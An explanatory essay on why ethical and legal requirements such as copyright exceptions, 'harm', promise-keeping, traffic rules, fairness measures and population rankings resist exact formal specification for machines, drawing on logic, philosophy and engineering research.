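In late 2020, researchers in Australia had three legally trained research assistants encode sections of the country's Copyright Act over two weeks. The three had already encoded legislation together. They used a programming language that adds defeasible rules to deontic logic and whose basic units, called atoms, work much like predicates.

In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including one for research or study and another for parody or satire. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of key atoms. Then they separately encoded three other sections, about what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of items two coders shared by the average number the two had written. They did this for the code as submitted and again after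 tidying it by hand, for example by removing words like "the" from names and putting verbs into the same tense.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, no shared vocabulary | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the disagreement was about notation. Tidying the notation alone raised the first week's agreement on atoms from about 4% to about 40%. Some of the remaining disagreement was about how finely to divide the text. One coder wrote a single atom for "research or study", while another split it into several. Coders also wrote equivalent rules in different ways. For a provision that covers literary works "other than a computer program", one coder put a "not" into the rule, and another wrote a general rule with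 a separate exception. The figures therefore overstate how differently the three coders understood the law. The meeting may not explain all of the improvement, because the sections were different in the second week and there were only three coders.

A shared vocabulary also produces less agreement than the table might suggest, because coders can use the same term and interpret it differently. The exception for research applies only to "fair" dealing with a work, and the Act lists five matters to consider when deciding what is fair. Three coders could all write an atom called fairDealing, score 100% for similarity, and still disagree about whether a student may copy a particular chapter. The project partly recognised this by having coders put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needed human interpretation, so that the next programmer can see that someone still has to settle the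 term's meaning.

Even if coders agreed, they could still be wrong. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the United States bankruptcy code into a tool that tells users how the law applies to them. Some elements of the text were clear and others needed interpretation. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied too harsh a standard, even when a team included a law student, and the participants did not notice. If programmers interpreted unclear terms arbitrarily, one would expect some tools to be too lenient and others too strict, but most of the errors went against people in debt.

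### Can "harm" be defined?

"Do no harm" may be the most familiar ethical requirement of all, and researchers have tried to define "harm" exactly. The simplest definition is counterfactual, which means that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If u measures how well off a person is, then

action a harms the person if u(what happened) < u(what would have happened without a)

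This gets many cases right. A robot that drops a tray on someone's foot has harmed that person, whereas a surgeon whose incision saves a patient's life has not, at least overall.

The definition fails when a second cause would have produced the same injury. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist, and another robot close behind would have hit her a moment later, with the same result, if the first had not. She is no worse off than she would have been without the first robot, so by this definition it did not harm her. The second robot never touched her, so it did not harm her either. The definition therefore implies that nobody harmed her, which is plainly wrong.

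Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern repaired the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). They replaced the simple comparison with a test for causation that Halpern had developed earlier. The test uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that state how each depends on the others. For the two robots, the equations could be:

- leader_hits = leader_drives_on
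- follower_hits = follower_drives_on and not leader_hits
- injury = leader_hits or follower_hits

Both robots drove on, and the leader hit the pedestrian while the follower did not. If we change only leader_drives_on to false, follower_hits becomes true and the injury still occurs. But Halpern's test lets us hold other variables at their actual values. If we keep follower_hits false and again suppose that the leader had stopped, there is no injury, so the leader's driving on counts as a cause. The follower's driving on does not, because if the follower had stopped, the leader would still have hit the pedestrian, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that.

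Beckers and his co-authors also compare the outcome with a default level of well-being. They need this for cases like the philosopher Ben Bradley's example, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then keeps them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, so the counterfactual definition counts this as harm. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. If the default is Robin's life without the clubs, he has not fallen below it, so there is no harm. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than the default, and if taking that action instead of some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

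The simple formula was wrong about the two robots, and a better formula fixed the error. The error did not come from an unsettled boundary, since everyone agrees that the leader harmed the pedestrian.

But the new definition determines which cases count as harm only after someone has supplied the default, the measure of well-being and the causal model. If an automated pharmacy withholds a drug and a patient stays ill, the pharmacy harmed the patient if the default is that the patient gets the drug, but only failed to help if the default is that the patient goes without. The choice of default seems to depend on whether the pharmacy owed the patient the drug, which is the kind of moral question people hoped a definition of harm would help to answer. The causal model also affects the result. If a modeller leaves out the variables for who hit whom and writes only that an injury occurs when either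 robot drives on, there are no variables left to hold fixed, and the leader alone no longer passes the test.

A system that must choose the less harmful of two options needs a measure of how much harm each would do. *Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, shows that adding up each person's expected harm can give unacceptable answers. So someone also has to decide how to combine harms to different people. The argument about rulings therefore applies to "harm" too, though the definition has made it much clearer what the rulings are about.

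### Rulings by people entitled to make them

A defender of formal specification can accept all of this and ask what is wrong with rulings. Lawmakers make them constantly. They decide that people become adults on a particular birthday, although people mature gradually, and they set speed limits to define how fast is too fast for a given road.

A precise rule can also work better than a vague one that is closer to the rule's purpose. The legal alcohol limit is an imperfect guide to who should be driving, because some drivers are dangerous below it and others would be safe above it. But it is easier to apply than a rule against driving "when unfit", which someone would have to interpret at every roadside stop, and it leaves less to argue about. Similarly, red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti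 and colleagues, 2015), and replacing that figure with a vague term would help nobody. Discretion also allows uneven treatment, since an officer who is free to overlook a small excess can do so only for some drivers. The article mostly argues for keeping human discretion in law enforcement, but it grants that automation can reduce bias and hold citizens to a more consistent standard.

This reply is largely convincing, but it depends on the right people making the rulings. In the experiments, students made them, often without realising it. This also happens outside experiments. Escher and colleagues mention a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the relevant law. Under Australia's constitution, only the courts can conclusively settle what a statute means, so even a careful encoding of the Copyright Act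 remains one reading among others. The paper on the speed-limit experiment recommends that a committee set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to inspection. Legislators could also draft rules for computers from the start, though this takes practice. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) uses a road transport regulation to show that laws suited to automatic enforcement are sometimes ambiguous too.

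How much a legitimate ruling achieves depends on why the term was unsettled. A ruling can settle a vague term almost completely, since any number within a reasonable range will serve and people mainly need to know which one applies. An open-textured term also needs someone with the power to revise the ruling when an unforeseen case arises, as doctors and legislators revised the definition of "dead". With a contested term, an authority can decide what the news feed will do, but the editor who loses has no reason to change her mind about what democracy requires.

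Authority helps least with thick terms, such as "kind" and "cruel". A parliament can set the voting age by law, but it can't make an act kind by defining it as kind. Suppose a statute defined cruelty to care-home residents as causing them physical injury. A robot that kept a confused resident in bed by frightening him would comply with the statute but still be treating him cruelly.

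## Exceptions that cannot be listed in advance

A requirement can resist formal specification even when all of its terms are clear. Suppose a household robot must do what it has promised, which engineers write as the rule promised(x) → do(x). There is seldom any doubt about what the robot promised or whether it did it, but the rule needs exceptions. If the robot promised at breakfast to hand over the car keys, and its owner is drunk by the evening, it should keep the keys. Engineers can add an exception for drunk owners, and further exceptions as they think of them. Some philosophers argue that this work has no end because morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no code of rules, however long, captures everything it requires.

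### When a promise stops counting

McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that a kind person relies on a trained sensitivity to what each situation calls for. He rejected the view that a good person deduces what to do from universal principles and the facts of the situation, which is much how a rule component works. Following Aristotle, he thought that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However carefully people wrote down their principles, they would meet cases in which applying the principles mechanically struck them as wrong, and not necessarily because they had changed their minds.

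The exceptions to an ethical requirement are hard to list partly because they come from all the other requirements. Kindness usually means paying attention to people's feelings. But sometimes another person's rights matter more than whether someone will be upset, and a kind person has to be able to tell when this is so. A specification of kindness would therefore need to include a good deal about fairness, and by the same reasoning about honesty, courage and so on.

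Jonathan Dancy developed a more radical view called particularism. *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a more cautious form of it, in which there may be some moral principles but sound moral judgement doesn't depend on them. The main support for particularism is holism about reasons, the claim that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. Dancy's clearest example is non-moral. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

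Promises seem to work similarly. Having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but it may be no reason at all if the act is immoral or if someone extracted the promise by threats. Dancy also asks about a person who has promised not to keep their next three promises, which would give them a reason to break each one.

The argument that follows from this has four steps:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another.
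2. Whether it does so depends on other features of the case, and these have no finite list.
3. A formal specification is finite, so it can mention only finitely many of those features.
4. Any formal specification of such a requirement therefore gives a wrong answer in some possible cases.

Dancy supports the second premise by trying to complete the rule about promises. He first adds "and the act is not immoral", then "and nobody used duress", and the process "has no obvious stopping point". However, he allows that people may eventually run out of counterexamples and be left with a very long formula that nobody can fault. The objection to that formula is that it guarantees a reason is present without identifying which part of it is the reason. The robot should wake its owner at six because it promised to. The absence of duress isn't a second reason for waking her; it only enables the promise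 to be a reason. This distinction matters to a philosopher who wants to explain why acts are right, but an engineer who only wants the robot to do the right thing could still use the formula.

The first premise need not hold for everything, either. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), written with Richard Holton, Garrett Cullity examines a weaker particularism, on which some features count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. If that is right, a ban on torturing people for amusement may have no exceptions to list, while the duty to keep promises has many.

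### Outweighing a reason and cancelling it

In ordinary logic, and in the algebra that Fox and Fortes Rey used, learning something new never removes a conclusion. Default logic, a standard way of handling exceptions that Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, allows new information to remove one. A default A ⇒ B means that if A is true and nothing blocks the step, the system concludes B.

John Horty turned this into a theory of reasons, in which A is a reason for B whenever a default of this kind is active. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, use the example of someone who suspects that raccoons have been in the back yard, because something has broken into the garbage and the tracks look like raccoon prints. Simplified a little, a rule component using such defaults works as follows:

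1. Collect the facts.
2. Remove every default that the facts cancel.
3. Activate each remaining default whose premise is true.
4. If two active defaults support incompatible conclusions, drop the one with lower priority.
5. Accept the conclusions of those that are left.

Exceptions can enter at the second step or the fourth. If a neighbour saw a dog at the bins, that is a competing reason, but the prints are still some evidence of raccoons. If the neighbour's children had been making prints with a rubber stamp, the prints would be no evidence of raccoons. Nair and Horty call this undercutting defeat. McDowell had described something similar in a courageous person, for whom the danger is "silenced" as a reason for leaving rather than outweighed by the need to stay.

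What a robot should do after breaking a promise depends on whether the promise was outweighed or never counted. If the robot fails to wake its owner at six because it was helping a neighbour out of a burning house, the promise still counted, and the robot owes its owner an explanation. If a burglar forced it to promise to leave the back door open, it owes the burglar nothing, because that promise never counted.

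### Encoding "stop at red"

A small set of defaults for a traffic light could look like this:

- r1: red ⇒ stop
- r2: red and ambulance_on_call ⇒ go
- r3: officer_directing ⇒ cancel r1
- r4: officer_waves_on ⇒ go
- r5: officer_signals_halt ⇒ stop
- r2 has priority over r1

An ordinary car at a red light activates only r1, so it stops. An ambulance on a call activates both r1 and r2, which conflict, and r2 takes priority. The red light is still a reason for the ambulance to stop, so engineers might add a further duty, such as giving way to cross traffic. If a police officer is directing traffic, r3 removes r1 before the system considers any conflict, and a car follows only the officer's signals.

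Suppose an ordinary car is first in the queue at a red light and an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind. The junction is empty, and the car could let the ambulance through by rolling two metres over the line. Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention that human drivers often easily understand moving past a red light for an emergency vehicle. But the car is not an ambulance and no officer is present, so the rules require it to stay where it is. The program does not flag this case as unusual, because it assumes that no exception applies unless one is listed.

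Each exception is easy to add once someone has thought of the case. Engineers can add a default that lets a car cross a red light to make way for an ambulance, but that default will need its own exception for when the car would end up on a tram track. Someone will then point out that a faulty light can stay red all night, which requires another exception.

### Which premise the replies attack

Horty's reply to Dancy is that finitely many defaults can represent a reason that changes direction. The drug example needs only three:

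- looks_red ⇒ red
- looks_red and took_drug ⇒ blue
- took_drug ⇒ cancel the first default

If an object looks red, most people have a reason to believe it is red, but someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red has a reason to believe it is blue. The first premise of the argument can therefore be true of a requirement that people can write down completely. In a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) describes the book as mainly concerned with using logical theory to inform philosophy, and this result is a good example of that use.

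Ridge and McKeever (2016) report the same point less formally in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. Kant arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law, yet nobody calls him a particularist. Dancy has answered that if reasons vary in this way, any principles that happened to fit them would be "cosmic accidents". This worry matters to engineers because a rule that fits the known cases by accident may not fit the next one. But whether the fit would be an accident depends on why acts are right or wrong, which holism doesn't settle.

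Horty's reply does not dispute the second premise. Default logic can account for the drug, but only if somebody knows about it and writes it in. Ridge and McKeever describe a proposal by Holton that has the same limit. Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. Each principle then has no exceptions, yet Holton still denies that any finite set of them could explain every moral truth. A program can evaluate "that's it" only against the principles it already contains, so the program driving the car in front of the ambulance would have found no overriding principle, and the car would have stayed where it was.

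Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attack the second premise. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts from a case in which people learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. They then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again. (The example doesn't require holism, because the broken promise might count against the act throughout and only be outweighed for a while.) Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people learn words like "right" from finitely many cases and then apply them to new ones. If right acts had no pattern in common, learners would have nothing to pick up. They conclude that there must be a pattern and that the exceptions must be part of it.

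McDowell had offered a different account of learning two decades earlier. A pupil sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and can then carry on alone. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks that guessing a universal formula from the same few instances would be no less remarkable. On his view, pupils can carry on alone because people share a sense of which situations are alike. He cites Wittgenstein's example of someone who learns to add 2, gets as far as 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008. Nothing the person did earlier ruled that out, so even arithmetic depends on people agreeing about what counts as doing the same thing.

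This shows that following a rule may not consist in having a formula in mind. But the argument gives much weaker support to the claim that ethics resists specification, because it applies equally to adding 2, which any computer can do. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu (2013) replies more directly to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, arguing that they have given no compelling reason to deny that acts with the same moral property can lack any shared descriptive pattern.

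Still, it would be surprising if people could learn to judge new cases and largely agree about them without any regularity to learn. But engineers may be unable to specify that regularity, because a regularity can exist even if nobody can write it down. Most people can recognise a friend's face after a few meetings, but hardly any could state a rule that identifies it. Similarly, describing the pattern in right acts might require predicates that nobody has defined, or a formula too long to check. Whether a trained model could learn the pattern from examples is a separate question. If there is such a pattern, the exceptions could be finite in number, so the second premise may be too strong. Even so, nobody can list the exceptions in advance, and this weaker premise is enough to leave a specification gap.

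People have no list of all the exceptions either. Some critics whom Ridge and McKeever discuss think of moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in entirely new ones. If they are right, a rule component that also fails in such cases isn't necessarily worse than a wise person, though it may fail in cases that are much less new.

### Dutch traffic law

Traffic should be a good setting for written rules. Strangers have to coordinate at speed, so legislators keep the rules concrete, and traffic law has far fewer rules than tax or immigration law. In 2017 Henry Prakken, who works on computer models of legal reasoning, examined how well Dutch traffic law would suit self-driving cars.

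Prakken concluded that existing defeasible logics could represent much of the structure of Dutch traffic law, either with priorities between rules or by compiling the priorities into explicit exception clauses. The rules often conflict, but the law usually states which one wins. Traffic signs have priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and the instructions of authorised officials over both. If several speed limits apply, the lowest is valid. Exceptions are mostly explicit permissions. Drivers must keep to the right as much as possible, for example, but need not do so in a motorway traffic jam. Where the text is unclear, a court can decide. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or pulling out, must give way to everyone else, whatever the other priority rules say.

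The difficulty comes mainly from one short article, which forbids road users to cause danger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. It also works as an unwritten exception to every specific rule, because a driver must not do what a rule permits or requires if that would endanger someone. By adding this general clause, legislators have in effect acknowledged that their list of exceptions is incomplete. Prakken's sketch of a complete list of exceptions to the duty to keep right includes traffic jams and an official's instruction, and ends with "other exceptions".

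Other provisions depend on common sense. Road users must not cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions, and drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. Liability law adds expectations that no rule spells out. A car's owner usually has to pay for injuries to a cyclist or pedestrian unless the accident was beyond the driver's control, and the courts very rarely accept that it was. Drivers therefore have to anticipate other people's mistakes, such as cycling without lights after dark, which one court remarked is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam.

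Prakken compared three ways to make a car comply with the law. In the first, which he called regimentation, engineers design the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and they may verify this before it goes on the road. Regimentation works less well as the environment becomes more complex, because nobody can predict everything the car will meet.

In the second, the car reasons about the law as it drives. Logic handles known exceptions and priorities, but it cannot detect when a new exception is needed. Prakken also considered programs that build arguments from past court cases, which lawyers have used for vague concepts. He doubted they would help, because Dutch case law on accidents is too sparse and inconsistent to guide a car's driving, and because the best-known programs build arguments for opposing sides.

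The third approach trains the car on many situations. Prakken thought this might be realistic for modest systems. He also thought a car's inability to explain its decisions mattered less than it would in a courtroom, since the main aim is lawful behaviour. But training doesn't guarantee that the car will obey the law, so engineers have to rely on tests.

None of the three was good enough alone, and all of them needed a formal version of the traffic rules. Engineers can't test whether even a trained car obeys the law until they know what the law requires, which depends on how dozens of rules override one another. For the vague terms and general clauses, Prakken suggested that government and industry, perhaps with insurers, agree on standards for how cars should behave. Such a standard only has to describe a way of driving that stays within the law, without capturing the full meaning of "danger".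 This is a sensible way to make ordinary driving lawful, but it helps less at the red light with the ambulance behind, where always staying within the listed rules is wrong.

### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Newer work has looked for ways to let a car break a traffic rule without listing every occasion for it. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the necessity defence in American law. A defendant who uses it admits to breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative and that obeying would have led to greater harm. They propose that a car may set aside a traffic rule if four conditions hold:

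- breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe
- the car cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules
- the car predicts that obeying would cause greater harm
- breaking the rule does not violate the duty of care to another road user

This improves on a list because it covers a car that crosses a lane marking to avoid a child and would also cover an obstacle that nobody had imagined. Engineers need its unsettled terms defined before they can use it, so the paper counts any collision as harm, whatever its severity, and turns the duty of care into a minimum distance that varies with things like speed and road surface.

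The test still misses some cases. The car in front of the ambulance faces no imminent collision, so the first condition fails and the car must stay behind the line. The same condition fails in *People v. Morris*, a case about someone who drove recklessly while trying to reach a hospital. D'Amato and colleagues quote with approval the California judge who wrote in that case that citizens need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Under their test, an automated car with a bleeding passenger and an empty road ahead would have to keep to the speed limit. D'Amato and colleagues may accept that, since they want automated cars to follow the code strictly so that lawmakers can change how the cars drive by changing the code. But their test is then narrower than the legal principle behind it.

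They also rely on judgements of similarity that no rule supplies. A Texas court held that drivers may leave their lane, if it is prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues think it safe to assume that the same exception covers pedestrians and other fallen objects. They are surely right, but they reached that conclusion in the way McDowell describes, by seeing that the new cases are like the old ones.

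Another approach separates breaking a rule from deserving a penalty for it. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) encodes the British Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into a program. In the paper's simulation, a monitor like a roadside camera records every vehicle that moves through a red light as a potential violation. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to go. It classes an ambulance's violation as "mitigated" and an ordinary car's as "punishable". It recognises only the exceptions written into the rules, so a car that moved through a red light to make way for the ambulance would get a penalty.

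Sartor and Wyner's later framework addresses this directly. They state that an exhaustive list of abnormal situations is impossible, and they add a condition to the rule about stop signs, so that a vehicle must stop unless "there is an exception for the vehicle". Emergency vehicles satisfy the exception automatically. Any other vehicle can satisfy it by having a justification at the time, such as rushing a patient to hospital. The validator later receives the justification, together with what the vehicle perceived and how it reasoned, and decides whether to impose a penalty. Vehicles start with a stock of points and become less willing to break rules as they lose them. (Obligations that arise only after a violation raise logical problems of their own.)

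The new clause is open-ended enough to cover the car in front of the ambulance, but it is far too broad because it doesn't limit what counts as a justification. Sartor and Wyner mention being in a hurry as one goal that might lead a vehicle to take more risks, and a car carrying a hurried commuter would satisfy the clause as well as one carrying a dying patient. A separate check makes a vehicle obey the relevant rules whenever it detects someone it might hit, but everything else depends on the validator. Sartor and Wyner leave the hardest part of the validator's job, judging circumstances that no rule covers, to future work, and suggest that it might compare them with earlier cases. Prakken's doubts about sparse case law would apply there too, at least until the validators had built up a body of decisions. The framework is so far a proof of concept, without measurements of how well it works.

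Engineers could specify part of this arrangement exactly. They could require the car to record its reason whenever it crosses a red light, and a reviewer to examine that reason later. This rule needs no list of exceptions, and software can check whether the car and the reviewer comply. It would be valuable for accountability, and reviewers could turn their decisions into new rules. But the review happens after the car has acted. When the ambulance pulls up behind, the car has a few seconds to decide whether the situation justifies crossing the line.

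## Requirements that cannot all be met together

Requirements can conflict even when their terms are clear and nobody has forgotten an exception. For example, a car waiting at a stop line in front of an ambulance ought to stay behind the line and ought to make way, but it cannot do both. Some duties conflict only in certain situations, while some sets of requirements can never all be met, however well a system is built. In other cases, a system could act on either of two values, but nobody has a common measure for choosing between them.

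### Two people and one rescuer

Many conflicts are easy to resolve. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind. The borrower owes the friend the weapon, but protecting people from harm matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* calls a conflict a genuine dilemma only if neither duty overrides the other. Even a single rule can produce such a conflict if it applies to two people at once.

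*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a test of such a rule on a small wheeled robot. The robot had to cross an arena containing a virtual hole while other robots, standing in for people, drove towards the hole, which they could not detect. Every half second, software simulated about 30 possible next moves and estimated how dangerous each would be for the robot and for the "people". If every move was equally safe for the people, the robot chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that was least dangerous for the people, even at the risk of a collision.

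When one person was in danger, the robot blocked that person's path and diverted them in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two people towards the hole from equal distances. The robot saved at least one person in 19 of 33 runs (58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both. It saved nobody in the other 14, and in one of these it tried to reach both people at once until it was too late to help either. The successes came from noise, because small differences in position and timing meant that the software sometimes detected danger to one person first, so the robot set off to help that one.

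A programmer could easily have broken the tie, for example by making the robot choose at random. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaker because they thought it should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. So the 14 failures show that the robot's rule was incomplete, not that nobody can formalise a duty to rescue. Some philosophers would say the real duty here is to save one person or the other, since that is the best anyone can do. Engineers could write this as a formula, and it would stop the robot from hesitating, but it wouldn't determine which person to save. A random choice that seems fair between two adults may seem wrong between an adult and a toddler.

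Engineers may not notice a conflict like this in advance. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people could obey all of them in all circumstances. The rescue rule meets this test because there could be a world in which only one person at a time ever approaches a hole. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a program on a five-by-five grid and checked every possible run. They proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and had a clear path to them, that person never fell into the hole. They had not necessarily expected this to be true of both people. Whenever both people moved at once, the hole lay between the robot and the second person, so the robot never had to choose. They note that a different method of selecting the robot's first move would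 have changed the outcome.

A conflict between requirements can also produce a contradiction in a rule component that uses deontic logic. Suppose its premises are that the robot ought to save the first person, ought to save the second, and cannot save both. Most systems of deontic logic include the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. If "ought" also implies "can", it follows that the robot can save both, which contradicts the last premise. Engineers then have to give up one of these principles or deny that both duties apply, and philosophers have debated which to do for about sixty years.

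### Fairness measures that conflict

The conflict at the hole ends when one of the two people walks away. A more persistent conflict came to light in COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they go together, using four quantities that researchers can calculate for each group:

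- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

The last two are shares of those who don't reoffend and of those who do, not of the whole group.

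In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN × (1 − FNR) of these have a high-risk rating. For each of these correct ratings there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If the positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same in two groups but the base rate differs, the false positive rate has to differ too. Suppose the positive predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program gives a high-risk rating to 400 of them and to 100 of the 500 others, so the false positive rate is 0.20. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The program gives a high-risk rating to 160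 of them and to 40 of the 800 others, so the false positive rate is 0.05. People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk rating if they belong to the first group.

Engineers could equalise the false positive rates by giving 160 of those 800 people a high-risk rating instead of 40. But a high-risk rating would then be right only half the time in the second group, compared with 80% of the time in the first. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the program makes no false positives at all. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. (The base rates may themselves reflect how closely the police watch each group.)

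Each measure is a ratio of counts, so engineers could combine the requirements in one exact formula, but no imperfect program could satisfy it with these base rates. Replacing the rules with a learned model would not help, because the identity holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk, including a neural network, a points table or a judge's intuition. A model trained on people's opinions about fairness would still fall short on at least one of the measures, even if nobody had chosen which.

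The choice need not be arbitrary. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, there is a strong case for worrying most about people wrongly rated high-risk. If it leads to extra support, a false positive does much less damage. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that the same instrument's effects can depend on how people use it.

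### Ranking whole populations

The fairness conflict depends on a fact about the world, the difference in base rates. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on conflicts that don't depend on any such fact. They come from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people at different levels of welfare. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems in this field. One of the simplest shows that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy four conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

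1. Some population of very happy, equally well-off people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making everyone happier and also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
3. If a group is well off and enough other people are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, at a given level in between.
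4. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and happier than everyone in the other, the happier population is better.

We start with the very happy population from the first condition, make its members slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This is no worse, by the second condition. We then give everyone the same welfare, at a level where life is still barely worth living. This is no worse either, by the third condition. Finally, we make everyone very slightly happier, which is better by the fourth condition. The final population must therefore be better than the original one, but the first condition implies that it is not, because everyone's life is still barely worth living.

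Eckersley argues that this is a practical problem for systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as a program that helps allocate doctors' time. If the program gives every outcome a score, it ranks every pair of outcomes, and the ranking must violate at least one condition. Learning the scores from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. The people giving feedback will face the same conflicts when they compare pairs of outcomes.

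The theorem applies to learned rankings, but it is less clear how often it matters. It covers all possible populations, including enormous ones, while a program that assigns hospital appointments compares a few options and may never encounter the four populations in the proof. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect small decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support systems, but does not measure how often. Some philosophers would give up the first condition and accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that view into a system when people disagree so much about it.

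### When neither option is better

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, who depended on him. The student might know exactly what each choice would achieve and still not find either one better, yet the options don't seem exactly equal either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) call options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

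The main argument that such options exist is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz's version is about someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a higher salary, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
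4. The original careers were therefore not equally good, because if they had been, the improvement would have made law the better choice.

No way of giving each career a single score fits these judgements. Since neither original career is better, both must have the same score, say 70. The improved legal career must then score more than 70, so it would be better than the musical career, which contradicts the third step. Choosing other numbers doesn't help, because for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger.

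Engineers still combine competing objectives into single scores. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how self-driving cars select a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning researchers may similarly combine moral goals into one reward function.

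Critics of the argument think the careers might be comparable after all, perhaps because one is better and we don't know which. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparable options from cases where "better than" is vague, which would make this another problem of unsettled terms. These objections seriously challenge the philosophical conclusion, but they don't help engineers much. If the right weights exist but nobody knows them, or if many sets are equally acceptable, engineers still can't justify using one exact set.

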